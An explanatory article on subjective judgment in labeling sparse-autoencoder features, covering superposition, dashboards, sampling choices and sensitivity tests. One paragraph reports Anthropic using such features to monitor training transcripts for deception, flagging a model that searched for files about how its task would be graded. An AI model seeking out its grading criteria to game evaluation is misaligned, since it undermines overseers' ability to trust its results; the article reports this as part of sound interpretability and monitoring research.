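# Subjective judgment in labeling and interpreting sparse-autoencoder features

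## Sparse-autoencoder features and the points at which someone must judge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components, called features, chosen from a set of often tens of thousands and sometimes millions. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But training produces only numbers, so someone has to look at where a feature is active and write down what it seems to represent. For many features, a language model now does this, and a second model often scores the result. It is an open question how far these scores match human judgments of a feature, and how far they only build in the habits of the people who designed the scoring.

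### Neurons, superposition and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Collecting the texts on which a neuron is most active and looking for what they have in common often fails to explain the neuron, because it may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic paper that set much of the pattern for later work, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

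The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activation vectors. These directions overlap, but the overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. Researchers still dispute how well this hypothesis describes real models.

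A neuron can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and text with four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7, so the model predicts better with a mixed neuron. The team concluded that changing the architecture would not produce a language model with clean neurons, and turned to splitting up the activity of a trained model.

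### The decomposition and its loss

An SAE approximates each activation vector like this:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the activation vector at one token, **b** is a fixed offset called the bias, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the activation of that feature, a number that is zero when the feature is absent and grows with how strongly it is present. The field uses "activation" for both the model's vector and the feature's single number. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the feature activations from **x**. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results to the bias. An SAE usually has many more directions than **x** has entries, so countless combinations would give the same vector. Requiring that few features be active at once narrows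 the choice.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a loss as small as possible, on average over a very large sample of tokens. With directions of length one, and with **x̂** for the SAE's approximation of **x**, the classic form is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where λ sets how much error to accept for sparser activations. Some newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

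An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation vector is (1.3, 1.7), the bias is (0.1, 0), λ is 0.1, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using only the third feature, at activation 2, gives (1.3, 1.6). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2, for a loss of 0.21. Using the first two features, at activations 1.2 and 1.7, reproduces the vector exactly, but the penalty alone is 0.29. Training on this loss therefore favors the slightly inaccurate reconstruction with one active feature.

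Nothing in this arithmetic refers to meaning. If the third feature is active on recipes, a person or a language model finds that out later. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write that features emerge as "unlabeled latent variables". Papers sometimes pass over this gap between the loss and meaning. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same two-term loss and then immediately calls the resulting features highly monosemantic. That may accurately describe what people have found on inspecting them, but neither term of the loss measures monosemanticity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, state outright that the loss is "only a proxy" for the interpretable features they wanted.

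Researchers use judgment even before anyone writes a label, when they decide whether an SAE is good. Bricken and colleagues tried to guide this decision with a metric based on information theory, but it did not generally correspond to how interpretable the features seemed. They instead relied on several signals, listing manual inspection first.

The other difficulty is the number of features. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In the largest SAE, about 65% of features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, but that still leaves about 12 million to label, more than any team reads by hand.

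### The feature dashboard

A rater looks at a feature dashboard, a page that gathers the evidence about one feature. *SAEDashboard*, an open-source program for making such pages, began as an attempt to replicate Anthropic's published ones. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a help page of the main public website for browsing features, calls its layout "Anthropic-style". Raters in different places therefore work from much the same panels, and some of their agreement may come from this shared layout.

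One part of the dashboard covers what activates the feature. It shows examples of text that activate it, usually strongest first, with the active tokens highlighted. A histogram shows how often the feature reaches each activation level, and a density figure gives the share of all tokens on which it is active at all.

The other part covers the feature's effect on the model's output. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output weights gives an estimate of how much the feature raises or lowers each score, and the dashboard lists the tokens at both ends. In a one-layer model, the estimate is close to the real effect. In a deeper model, later layers can transform what the feature contributes, so the list is a rougher guide. The list is still useful evidence because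 SAE training of this kind uses only the activation vectors, so it does not build in a match between the promoted tokens and the activating texts.

Sometimes the text that activates a feature matches the tokens the feature promotes. Neuronpedia has a feature from a Llama 3.1 model that one language model labeled "dashboard" and another described as active on the word "dashboard" and its variants. The tokens it promotes most include "dashboard", "Dashboard" and "/dashboard", and it is active on about 4 tokens in 100,000. A feature from a larger model, Gemma 3, has a similar Neuronpedia label, about dashboard development and managed dashboard projects, but its most promoted tokens include "VIDED", "Resolved" and "tidy". Either the label describes only half of the feature, or the token list is noise, or the label is wrong, and a reader cannot tell which from the label.

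### The decisions left open

Someone labeling a feature from its dashboard must decide which examples to view, how broad to make the label, whether to describe the inputs that activate the feature or its effect on the model's output, whether the feature is one thing or several, and when to give up. Training the autoencoder does not settle these choices.

The choice of examples can affect a rater's judgment even of an easy feature. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic's share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. A rater who read only the top examples would label the feature without hesitation, but one who sampled at random from all the tokens that activate it would find that about one in five was not Arabic, and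 might want to know why.

Breadth is harder to judge, because most concepts, unlike a script, have no clear boundaries. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are nearly all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones occur on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues labeled another feature "transit infrastructure". It is active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. A label like "ways of getting through or across something" would cover the wormholes and the through-holes, but it would also fit many texts on which the feature may well be inactive. A rater has to decide whether it is worse for a label to miss cases where the feature activates or to include cases where it doesn't.

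The same weak activations make it unclear whether a feature represents one concept or several. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. They also suggest that the SAE may have separated concepts badly, other features may interfere, or the label may be slightly off. Under the first two explanations, the feature has one meaning without a sharp boundary. If the SAE has failed to separate two concepts, the feature has more than one meaning, but the examples look the same as they would if it had only one.

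A labeler must also decide whether to describe what activates a feature or what the feature promotes in the output. One feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* is most active on the word "the" in mathematical text, and a label written from the top examples would probably stop there. But the feature is also active on words like "special" and "this", and it promotes words like "denominator". "Predicts a noun phrase in mathematical text" covers all of this. Every feature in that one-layer model could be read both ways, but in deeper models the two readings often diverge. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how closely the tokens that most activate the feature match the tokens its direction points to. The output score measures how much turning the feature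 up promotes those same tokens. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in early layers tended to score high on input and those in late layers on output, while those in the middle scored low on both.

Those middle layers bear on the last decision, when to stop looking. Someone who stops too early can miss what a feature represents. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. One responded more to letters and one more to digits. The third followed no obvious rule, and a rater with two minutes per feature would have marked it as meaningless. It turned out to be active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which became clear only after someone noticed a token that decodes to six spaces.

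Persistence can also mislead when a feature has no clear meaning to find. Liu and Deng tested whether a feature's direction points to a coherent cluster of output tokens, and only about a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models passed. They set the cutoffs by inspecting features themselves, so the exact share depends partly on their judgment, and a feature that fails could still represent a topic or a style. But they also point out that a feature may work mainly by steering the attention of later layers, without lining up with any recognizable token. A persistent labeler can usually still write a description of such a feature from its top examples.

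### Where the labels go

These judgments matter mainly because researchers use labels to select features. Neuronpedia lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other vectors by the meaning of their labels, so a feature with a poor label is hard to find.

Circuit analysis, which tries to trace the steps by which a model reaches an answer, relies heavily on labels. For a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with a total of 425,984 features, of which roughly 10,700 to 31,100 received nonzero credit on any one example. Analysts prune a graph of such features and sort the rest into groups with a shared meaning. According to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, this takes a researcher one to two hours per graph. They had a language model label each feature from five activating texts and the tokens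 it promoted and suppressed, then sort the features by label alone, without rereading the texts. For questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, this method recovered a group for the unstated middle step (Texas) in 97 of 100 cases, so short labels can convey a good deal of information. On arithmetic, the group labels were too coarse to show structure that other work had already established. Patel and colleagues note that human annotators use much more than activating texts, including the prompt and the neighboring features.

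Monitoring relies more on individual labels. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes choosing features that matched a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, and flagging training transcripts on which those features were unusually active. One transcript was flagged because a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be graded. The same activation would seem less worrying if the feature were labeled "looking for hidden information". Anthropic also filtered out cases where the model was merely reading or writing fiction about a concept, and staff reviewed the most concerning cases.

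In steering, researchers turn a feature up or down to change what a model writes. A label based on the inputs that activate a feature can lead them to choose the wrong one. Arad and colleagues tried steering with a feature that is active on the word "primary". At moderate strength it had no relevant effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a feature that promotes "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, even though the feature's top activating tokens did not match that word. On the steering benchmark AxBench, dropping features with low output scores raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the larger Gemma 2 model and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

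## How researchers work out what a feature means

Most accounts of labeling features by hand come from the researchers who did it, in papers mainly about something else. They describe roughly the same steps. A researcher reads examples that activate the feature, guesses what they have in common, looks for counterexamples, compares the guess with the tokens the feature promotes, and settles on a wording. In practice, researchers go back and forth between these steps, and the label depends a good deal on what they happen to recognize.

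### From examples to a tested guess

In *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper on following a model's computation from prompt to answer, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that the easiest features to label were those active on particular words, which are common in early layers, and those that promote particular words, which are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers took more work, and for those the team also looked at which other features each one was connected to. They sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human labels more reliable, though they give no figures for this. Their features come from a transcoder, which is closely related to an SAE but learns to imitate what part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing the layer's activity. People interpret transcoder and SAE features using the same sort of dashboard.

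A guess about what a feature means can fail because the feature is active where the concept is absent or inactive where it is present. Bricken and colleagues tested for both problems in a few features by writing small programs that score how likely a string is to belong to the concept, then comparing the scores with the feature's activations. For a DNA feature, the program looked for strings made up only of the letters A, T, C and G. When the feature was weakly active, the program often found no DNA. The team read a sample of these disagreements, and all but two were DNA that the program's rule was too strict to count, such as "TGG AGT", which it rejected because of the space.

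A mismatch is weak evidence against a label by itself. In a random sample, the Arabic-script feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The main base64 feature had a correlation of only 0.38 with its program's scores. The team attributed this mostly to the program, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, and those have their own feature. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers kept the label both times, and someone less attached to it might have changed it.

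Bricken and colleagues call these features cherry-picked because they chose ones whose concept a program could recognize. Such a program is hard to write for a concept like fantasy games, which is their own example, so for most features researchers have to look for counterexamples by reading more text or making some up. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to automate the second approach by measuring how features respond to a set of related prompts. This cuts the initial analysis of a graph of the features behind a single prediction from hours to minutes, but so far only for narrow families of factual questions.

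Researchers can separately check a feature's label by testing how the feature affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues set a feature to zero and recorded which tokens the model then predicted less well. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, held a feature at its highest observed value, and read what the model wrote next. For the features they describe, the results fitted the labels.

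### The three base64 features

The best-documented hard case is the three base64 features. In an SAE with 512 features, a single feature, A/0/45, seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. In an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on the same model, three features together covered those tokens. Researchers call this feature splitting.

The examples clearly show that one base64 feature responds to letters (A/1/2357) and another to digits (A/1/2364), but the reason for the split is not obvious. One clue was that both features promote nearly the same base64 tokens, except that the digit feature promotes further digits much less. Bricken and colleagues traced this to how the model's text is divided into tokens. An adjacent 8 and 9 become the single token "89", so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore helps the model predict the next token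 even in a completely random string. A reader who knew nothing about tokens could still have labeled the feature "digits in base64", but might have taken the split for an accident of training.

The third feature, A/1/1544, was harder to interpret. Its examples were plainly base64, and it responded particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which gave a clue to its rule. Base64 encodes three bytes of data as four characters, and "ICAg" encodes three spaces, so the whole token encodes six. Runs of spaces are common in text and code but rare in data such as compressed images. This suggested that the feature responded to base64 that encodes readable text.

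To check, the team decoded the top examples of all three features. Decoding works only from the right starting point. If it starts one character late, the same token gives backspace codes instead of spaces. The researchers therefore took the stretch of each example that decoded to the most printable characters. The examples for A/1/1544 contained readable text, and those for the letter and digit features did not. Searching for the best stretch makes it easier to find text by luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the same method produced no readable text from the other features' examples. The comparison covers only top examples, so it does not show what A/1/1544 responds to when it is weakly active.

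Most readers would probably have stopped earlier, with a roughly accurate label. Someone who had never come across base64 might have written "random letters and digits". Someone who recognized it would have written "base64", which doesn't distinguish the three features because it is true of them all. A more careful reader might have noticed that the feature skipped many base64 tokens, failed to find the rule, and called the feature noisy.

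Testing the label "base64" on new text would not necessarily have shown that it was too broad. The label would do well in any test that compares base64 with ordinary prose. Finding the problem requires base64 strings on which the feature is inactive, and a labeler would be unlikely to look for those without already suspecting that the feature covers only part of base64. Bricken and colleagues suspected this because they had seen one feature turn into three and wanted to know why. A labeler who works through features one at a time would not have that evidence.

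### Two labels for the same feature

For base64, one label ended up clearly better than the rest. A/0/341, the feature from the 512-feature SAE that is most active on "the" in mathematical text, has two good labels, and Bricken and colleagues use both in the same paper. They list it as "the" in mathematics in one place and describe it as predicting mathematical noun phrases in another. The second label also accounts for the other words the feature is active on and the words it promotes.

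Which label is better depends on how it will be used. The label "'the' in mathematics" is easy to check against a text and describes the strongest activations. The noun-phrase label is harder to apply because it also seems to cover "every" and "of", so a reader would have to check whether the feature is active on those words. But it is more informative for someone who wants to know what happens when the feature is turned up.

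A larger SAE, with 16,384 features, has narrower versions of this feature for particular fields. One for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian". Researchers still have to choose whether to name each one after the word it is active on or the words it promotes. An even larger SAE has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", so their labels have to include the context to be useful.

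### Mistakes over addition

Looking at what comes next improves the label for A/0/341, but it can also produce a wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could plot a feature's activity on every one instead of relying on examples. From the plots, they found that they had made "numerous mistakes" when labeling features from ordinary text.

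One feature was active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. It had looked like a feature for sums ending in 5, because such sums followed in the examples, but a feature for those sums would also be active on 7 + 8. The two kinds of feature belong to different steps of the calculation, because the model first combines the final digits and then represents the result. The team also had trouble telling whether a feature was limited to certain numbers or only seemed to be because those numbers were common in the text they were reading.

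The team does not say how many labels were wrong, so we can't calculate an error rate. But its members were experienced, and the subject has exact answers. Few other concepts can be laid out in full like this, and the team expected to do much worse with, for example, dozens of slightly different features related to refusing a request.

### Grouping features by hand

Circuit tracing also requires researchers to judge which features belong together in a group, called a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that ends "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The team grouped them because all that matters for this prompt is that the word starts with a D. The differences between the features might matter for another prompt.

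The groups can be loose. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the Michael Jordan group includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes a feature for law and government in Texas that counts simply as a Texas feature when the question is about the state's capital. This is reasonable for explaining one answer, but it means that a name in such a graph often describes the part a feature plays in one prompt. Reusing "Michael Jordan" as a general label for the synergy feature would be badly misleading.

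Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their directions or connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and did not measure how coherent their groups were, leaving readers to judge. As a precaution, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions on the model. This prevented them from adjusting a label to fit the result, but it does not show whether someone else would have drawn the same groups.

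Patel and colleagues compared their machine-made groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and ten feature labels, and had to find the one label that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for machine groups of roughly similar size. The machine had sorted the features by these same labels, so the higher score does not show that its groups were better. The test also leaves out what people learn from the rest of the graph, for example by working backward from the answer. In a second test, the language model had to pick out the texts that activate a group's features, and human and machine groups both scored about 82%.

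### Watching other people explore features

The researchers in all of these cases were describing their own work, but Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) observed other people in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They built SAEfarer, a tool for browsing the features of text classification models, and tested it with five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability and knew about SAEs. Each student joined a two-hour video call, which included 30 minutes of free exploration; much of the rest was instruction, practice and an interview. They explored a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology, using an SAE with 6,144 features. The students were asked to find features that were associated with the model's predictions and errors. They didn't have to write labels, but they had to work out what the features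 meant to complete the task.

The students' main complaint was that they saw too little text. The tool showed the most active token with a few words on either side, which was sometimes not enough to identify the concept. If they copied a snippet into the box for testing new text, the activations could differ from those shown, because the model had originally processed the rest of the article too. This test could therefore fail even when a student's guess was right. Most of the students also wanted to see all the features active on a given text, which the tool did not offer.

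They also found features that made no sense to them or whose behavior they could not reproduce. One student thought the SAEs were not very good, and Kerrigan and colleagues list several ways to train better ones. It is therefore hard to say how often the reader failed to understand a feature and how often the feature had no clear meaning.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how ambiguous a short snippet can be. One feature activates most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle, while its weaker activations are more mixed. Kerrigan and colleagues count one of these, on the phrase "like something from the uss enterprise", as unrelated because the USS Enterprise is an aircraft carrier. But the phrase comes from an article about science and technology, and the next example on the list is about Star Trek fans, so it may well refer to the starship. If so, it supports a broader label such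 as "spacecraft, real or fictional".

Three of the students wanted to search for features by the words that activate them. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that goes further by starting from a list of concepts and retrieving features whose machine-written labels are close in meaning. This saves a lot of reading, but users inherit the mistakes in the labels, which the team acknowledges as a key limitation. For example, searching for "fox" consistently brings up features about Fox News.

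The SAEfarer study evaluated the tool's usability but did not check whether the students had understood the features correctly. The five students also had only half an hour with an unfamiliar model, so they are not representative of a team that has studied one for months. Still, the study records people getting stuck, which papers about successful labels seldom do.

### The missing failures

Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about the limits of their results. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases in the paper are successes and therefore a biased sample. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined. These figures are helpful, but they concern whole graphs rather than single labels, and the team itself decided what counted as satisfying. The researchers believe their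 method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they did not write down their guesses in advance or make a blind comparison.

There is even less evidence about single features. Bricken and colleagues mention features that made no sense at first and became clear on deeper inspection, but they do not say how many others did not. Other Anthropic staff helped explore the features at what the paper calls a "Feature Party", but the paper does not report what labels they proposed or how often they agreed. The base64 example could therefore mean that most obscure features would make sense with enough study, or that only a few would. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an outside critique of Anthropic's claims, similarly argues that if only some features track human concepts, researchers need to explain how they identify those.

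Wrong labels are even harder to notice than abandoned ones. The team found the mistakes about addition only because it could plot every case, and a similar mistake about a vaguer concept could stay in a paper unnoticed. Written accounts also tend to make the process of finding a label look more direct than it was. Readers may learn that someone recognized six spaces in "ICAgICAg", but not how many other hunches failed.

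An informal check by Bricken and colleagues bears on whether persistent researchers can find a meaning in anything. They trained an SAE on a copy of their model with its weights randomly shuffled. Many of the resulting features were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and were easy to label. For the others, they could not come up with labels that made much sense. So they did not see meaning everywhere, but a feature with an obvious label can come from a model whose learned structure is gone.

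## How the choice of examples changes the label

An easy label can also come from the collection of text a researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an early Google language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers looked up the sentences on which one of those numbers, neuron 221, was highest. The top sentences from 164,246 questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from a sample of online novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who searched only one of these collections would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

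### Different texts, different meanings

To find out how common this was, the team gathered 624,712 sentences from four collections and showed them to annotators in sets of ten. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, others the top ten for a random direction in BERT's activation space, and others ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, 27 of the 33 from random directions, and 4 of the 29 random sets. The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

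The figure for random sets understates how often a single annotator finds a pattern. In another 11 of those sets, one annotator found a pattern and the other did not, so someone working alone would have found one about a third of the time. But these patterns were weaker, covering about five of the ten sentences, compared with about seven for neurons and random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, so a common theme among top examples is poor evidence that a direction has any meaning in the model. They attributed the effect partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which makes the sentences furthest in any direction likely to be neighbors and to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. They named annotator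 error as a third cause.

SAE features are probably less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every collection has ten top-scoring sentences, even if the neuron's apparent concept never appears in it. An SAE feature is zero on most text, so a collection without the concept may provide no examples. But a feature that responds to several things could still look like a programming feature in code and a legal feature in court records, so the team's advice to check a label on more than one collection applies to SAEs too.

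### Sampling from the whole range

Even within one collection, a feature's top examples are an unusual sample. Bricken and colleagues thought that their earlier work had relied on top examples too heavily. Many neurons that respond to several concepts appear to respond to only one, because that concept fills their top examples. For their 2023 study, they therefore divided the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled evenly from them. An annotator formed one hypothesis about the whole feature and then judged each interval against it, and the higher intervals fitted better.

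Intervals of equal width can contain very different numbers of tokens. Suppose that a feature is active on 1,000 tokens and its highest activation is 11. On 800 of the tokens its activation is below 1, on 190 it is between 1 and 10, and on 10 it is above 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the method of choosing examples affects what a labeler sees:

| How the examples are chosen | Share with activation below 1 | Share with activation above 10 |
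|---|---|---|
| Ten top examples | 0% | 100% |
| Evenly from 11 intervals of equal width | 9% | 9% |
| Ten top examples, plus five from each quarter of the tokens ranked by activation | 53% | 34% |
| Evenly from ten groups with equal numbers of tokens, or at random | 80% | 1% |

Researchers use all of these methods. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how such choices affect automated scores, has a language model write labels from the ten highest-activating sentences. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mixture in the third row. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI samples from ten groups of equal size, while the N2G method takes up to 16 random examples. Two labels for the same feature may therefore differ because they were based on different examples.

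For the Arabic-script feature, the choice of examples probably affects a labeler's confidence more than the label, because nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are on Arabic but only a quarter of its weakest are. Some of the noise among the weak activations may come from the particular training run. Bricken and colleagues found a matching feature in a second model trained on the same data from a different random start. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the second feature was more specific to Arabic at activations below 1.

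Top examples can also make a label too narrow. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tested labels for neurons in image models by asking crowd workers which of 90 images per neuron contained the labeled concept. It found that labeling methods based only on highly activating images tended to produce labels that were too specific and did not describe weaker activations.

### What the Golden Gate Bridge label covers

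Counting Arabic characters is easy, but measuring how far a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge is not. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, rate how well a feature's label fits the text that activates it. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole text.
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words.
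- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the activating text.

Claude rated how consistent about 1,000 activations of each of four features were with that feature's label. The team had chosen these features because their meanings seemed straightforward. Claude rated the strong activations as highly consistent and gave weaker ones lower scores. The team checked some of the ratings by hand.

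Critics objected that the label "Golden Gate Bridge feature" describes only the strongest activations. Most activations are weak, and the critics read the team's own plot as showing that the median activation had nothing to do with the bridge. Overly strict scoring probably doesn't explain this, since even a vague connection to the text is enough for a score of 1.

Templeton and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behavior. They expected very weak activations not to mean much, and had found that setting small ones to zero could make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* gives this some support. Its SAE for a small model, Pythia-70M, reached a lower error with fewer active features after the lowest activations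 were removed and the sparsity penalty was changed. The gain came from both changes, so it does not show how much the weak activations mattered. Another evaluation, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, takes the same view and gives strong activations more weight in its score.

The reply is right for a single token in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues say they have only heuristic arguments.

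Weak activations could matter more in total than the top examples on which the label is based. If the 800 weak tokens in the invented example have an average activation of 0.5, their activations add up to 400, while those of the ten strongest, at an average of 10.5, add up to only 105. Bricken and colleagues did this kind of sum for the Arabic-script feature and found that most of the total activation fell on Arabic text. The same sum for the Golden Gate Bridge feature would resolve much of the argument.

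There is also evidence that a high activation is a poor guide to which features matter for an answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then turned off each active feature in turn and measured how much less the model favored "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five with the largest effects but ranked 70th by activation, and the California feature ranked 97th. The team calls this example somewhat cherry-picked. It also does not refute the reply, because it compares different features, while the reply is about strong and weak activations of the same feature. But it suggests that researchers should not ignore a feature just because it is faintly active.

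Weak activations can also matter to a feature's meaning. Templeton and colleagues found features for racism and other bias that are often most active on blatant abuse, but in some cases their weaker activations correspond to subtler discrimination. A label based on the top examples would leave out these subtler cases, which a human reader is most likely to miss. Similarly, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fair label for a feature's strongest activations, but it would mislead someone who treats any activation above zero as a sign of the bridge.

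### Text that should activate a feature but doesn't

The 0–3 scale measures specificity, or how often the concept is present when the feature is active. It does not measure sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Reading more activating examples does not help measure sensitivity, however well they cover the range of activations, because the feature was active on all of them.

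Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), in *Measuring Feature Sensitivity Using Dataset Filtering*, tested the sensitivity of the same four Anthropic features. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for relevance to each label. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test its feature. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most of the snippets that matched their labels, even those that Claude rated highly relevant. The brain-science feature was inactive throughout a passage about the growth of nerve fibers that Claude had rated 10, and the tourist feature was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat.

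Other features covered some of the gaps. One was active close to the word "brain", often where the brain-science feature was not. Another was active on descriptions of the history of tourist attractions, including every snippet that Claude had rated 9 or 10 for that concept. The transit feature's label is both too narrow and too broad. It excludes the through-hole instructions, on which the feature is weakly active, but includes a discussion of city traffic and tunnel boring, on which the feature is inactive.

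When a feature is inactive on text that matches its label, either the label or the feature could be at fault. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these two possibilities by testing features without using their labels. For each feature, they collected ten of the top activating examples and five more chosen at random with a preference for strong activations. Each example included ten tokens on either side of the active one. The language model GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten texts similar to these examples. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

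The team applied this to an SAE with about a million features for a Gemma 2 model. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues describe this as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity, though the 82 are only about 6% of the high scorers. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

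The new texts might have failed to activate the features because they were bad imitations, so human raters compared them with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. At least one rater was an author, but the blinding makes this less of a concern. The method may still have caused some failures. Eight features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero, in three cases possibly because the new texts began with the target words and so gave no context before them.

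Tian and colleagues found that text resembling a feature's examples usually activated the feature. In Anthropic's test, features were usually inactive on text that matched their labels. The two teams studied different models and SAEs, so their results are only loosely comparable. One likely reason for the difference is that a label can leave out details in the examples. When Tian and colleagues added machine-written labels to the prompt in early trials, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were sometimes too general.

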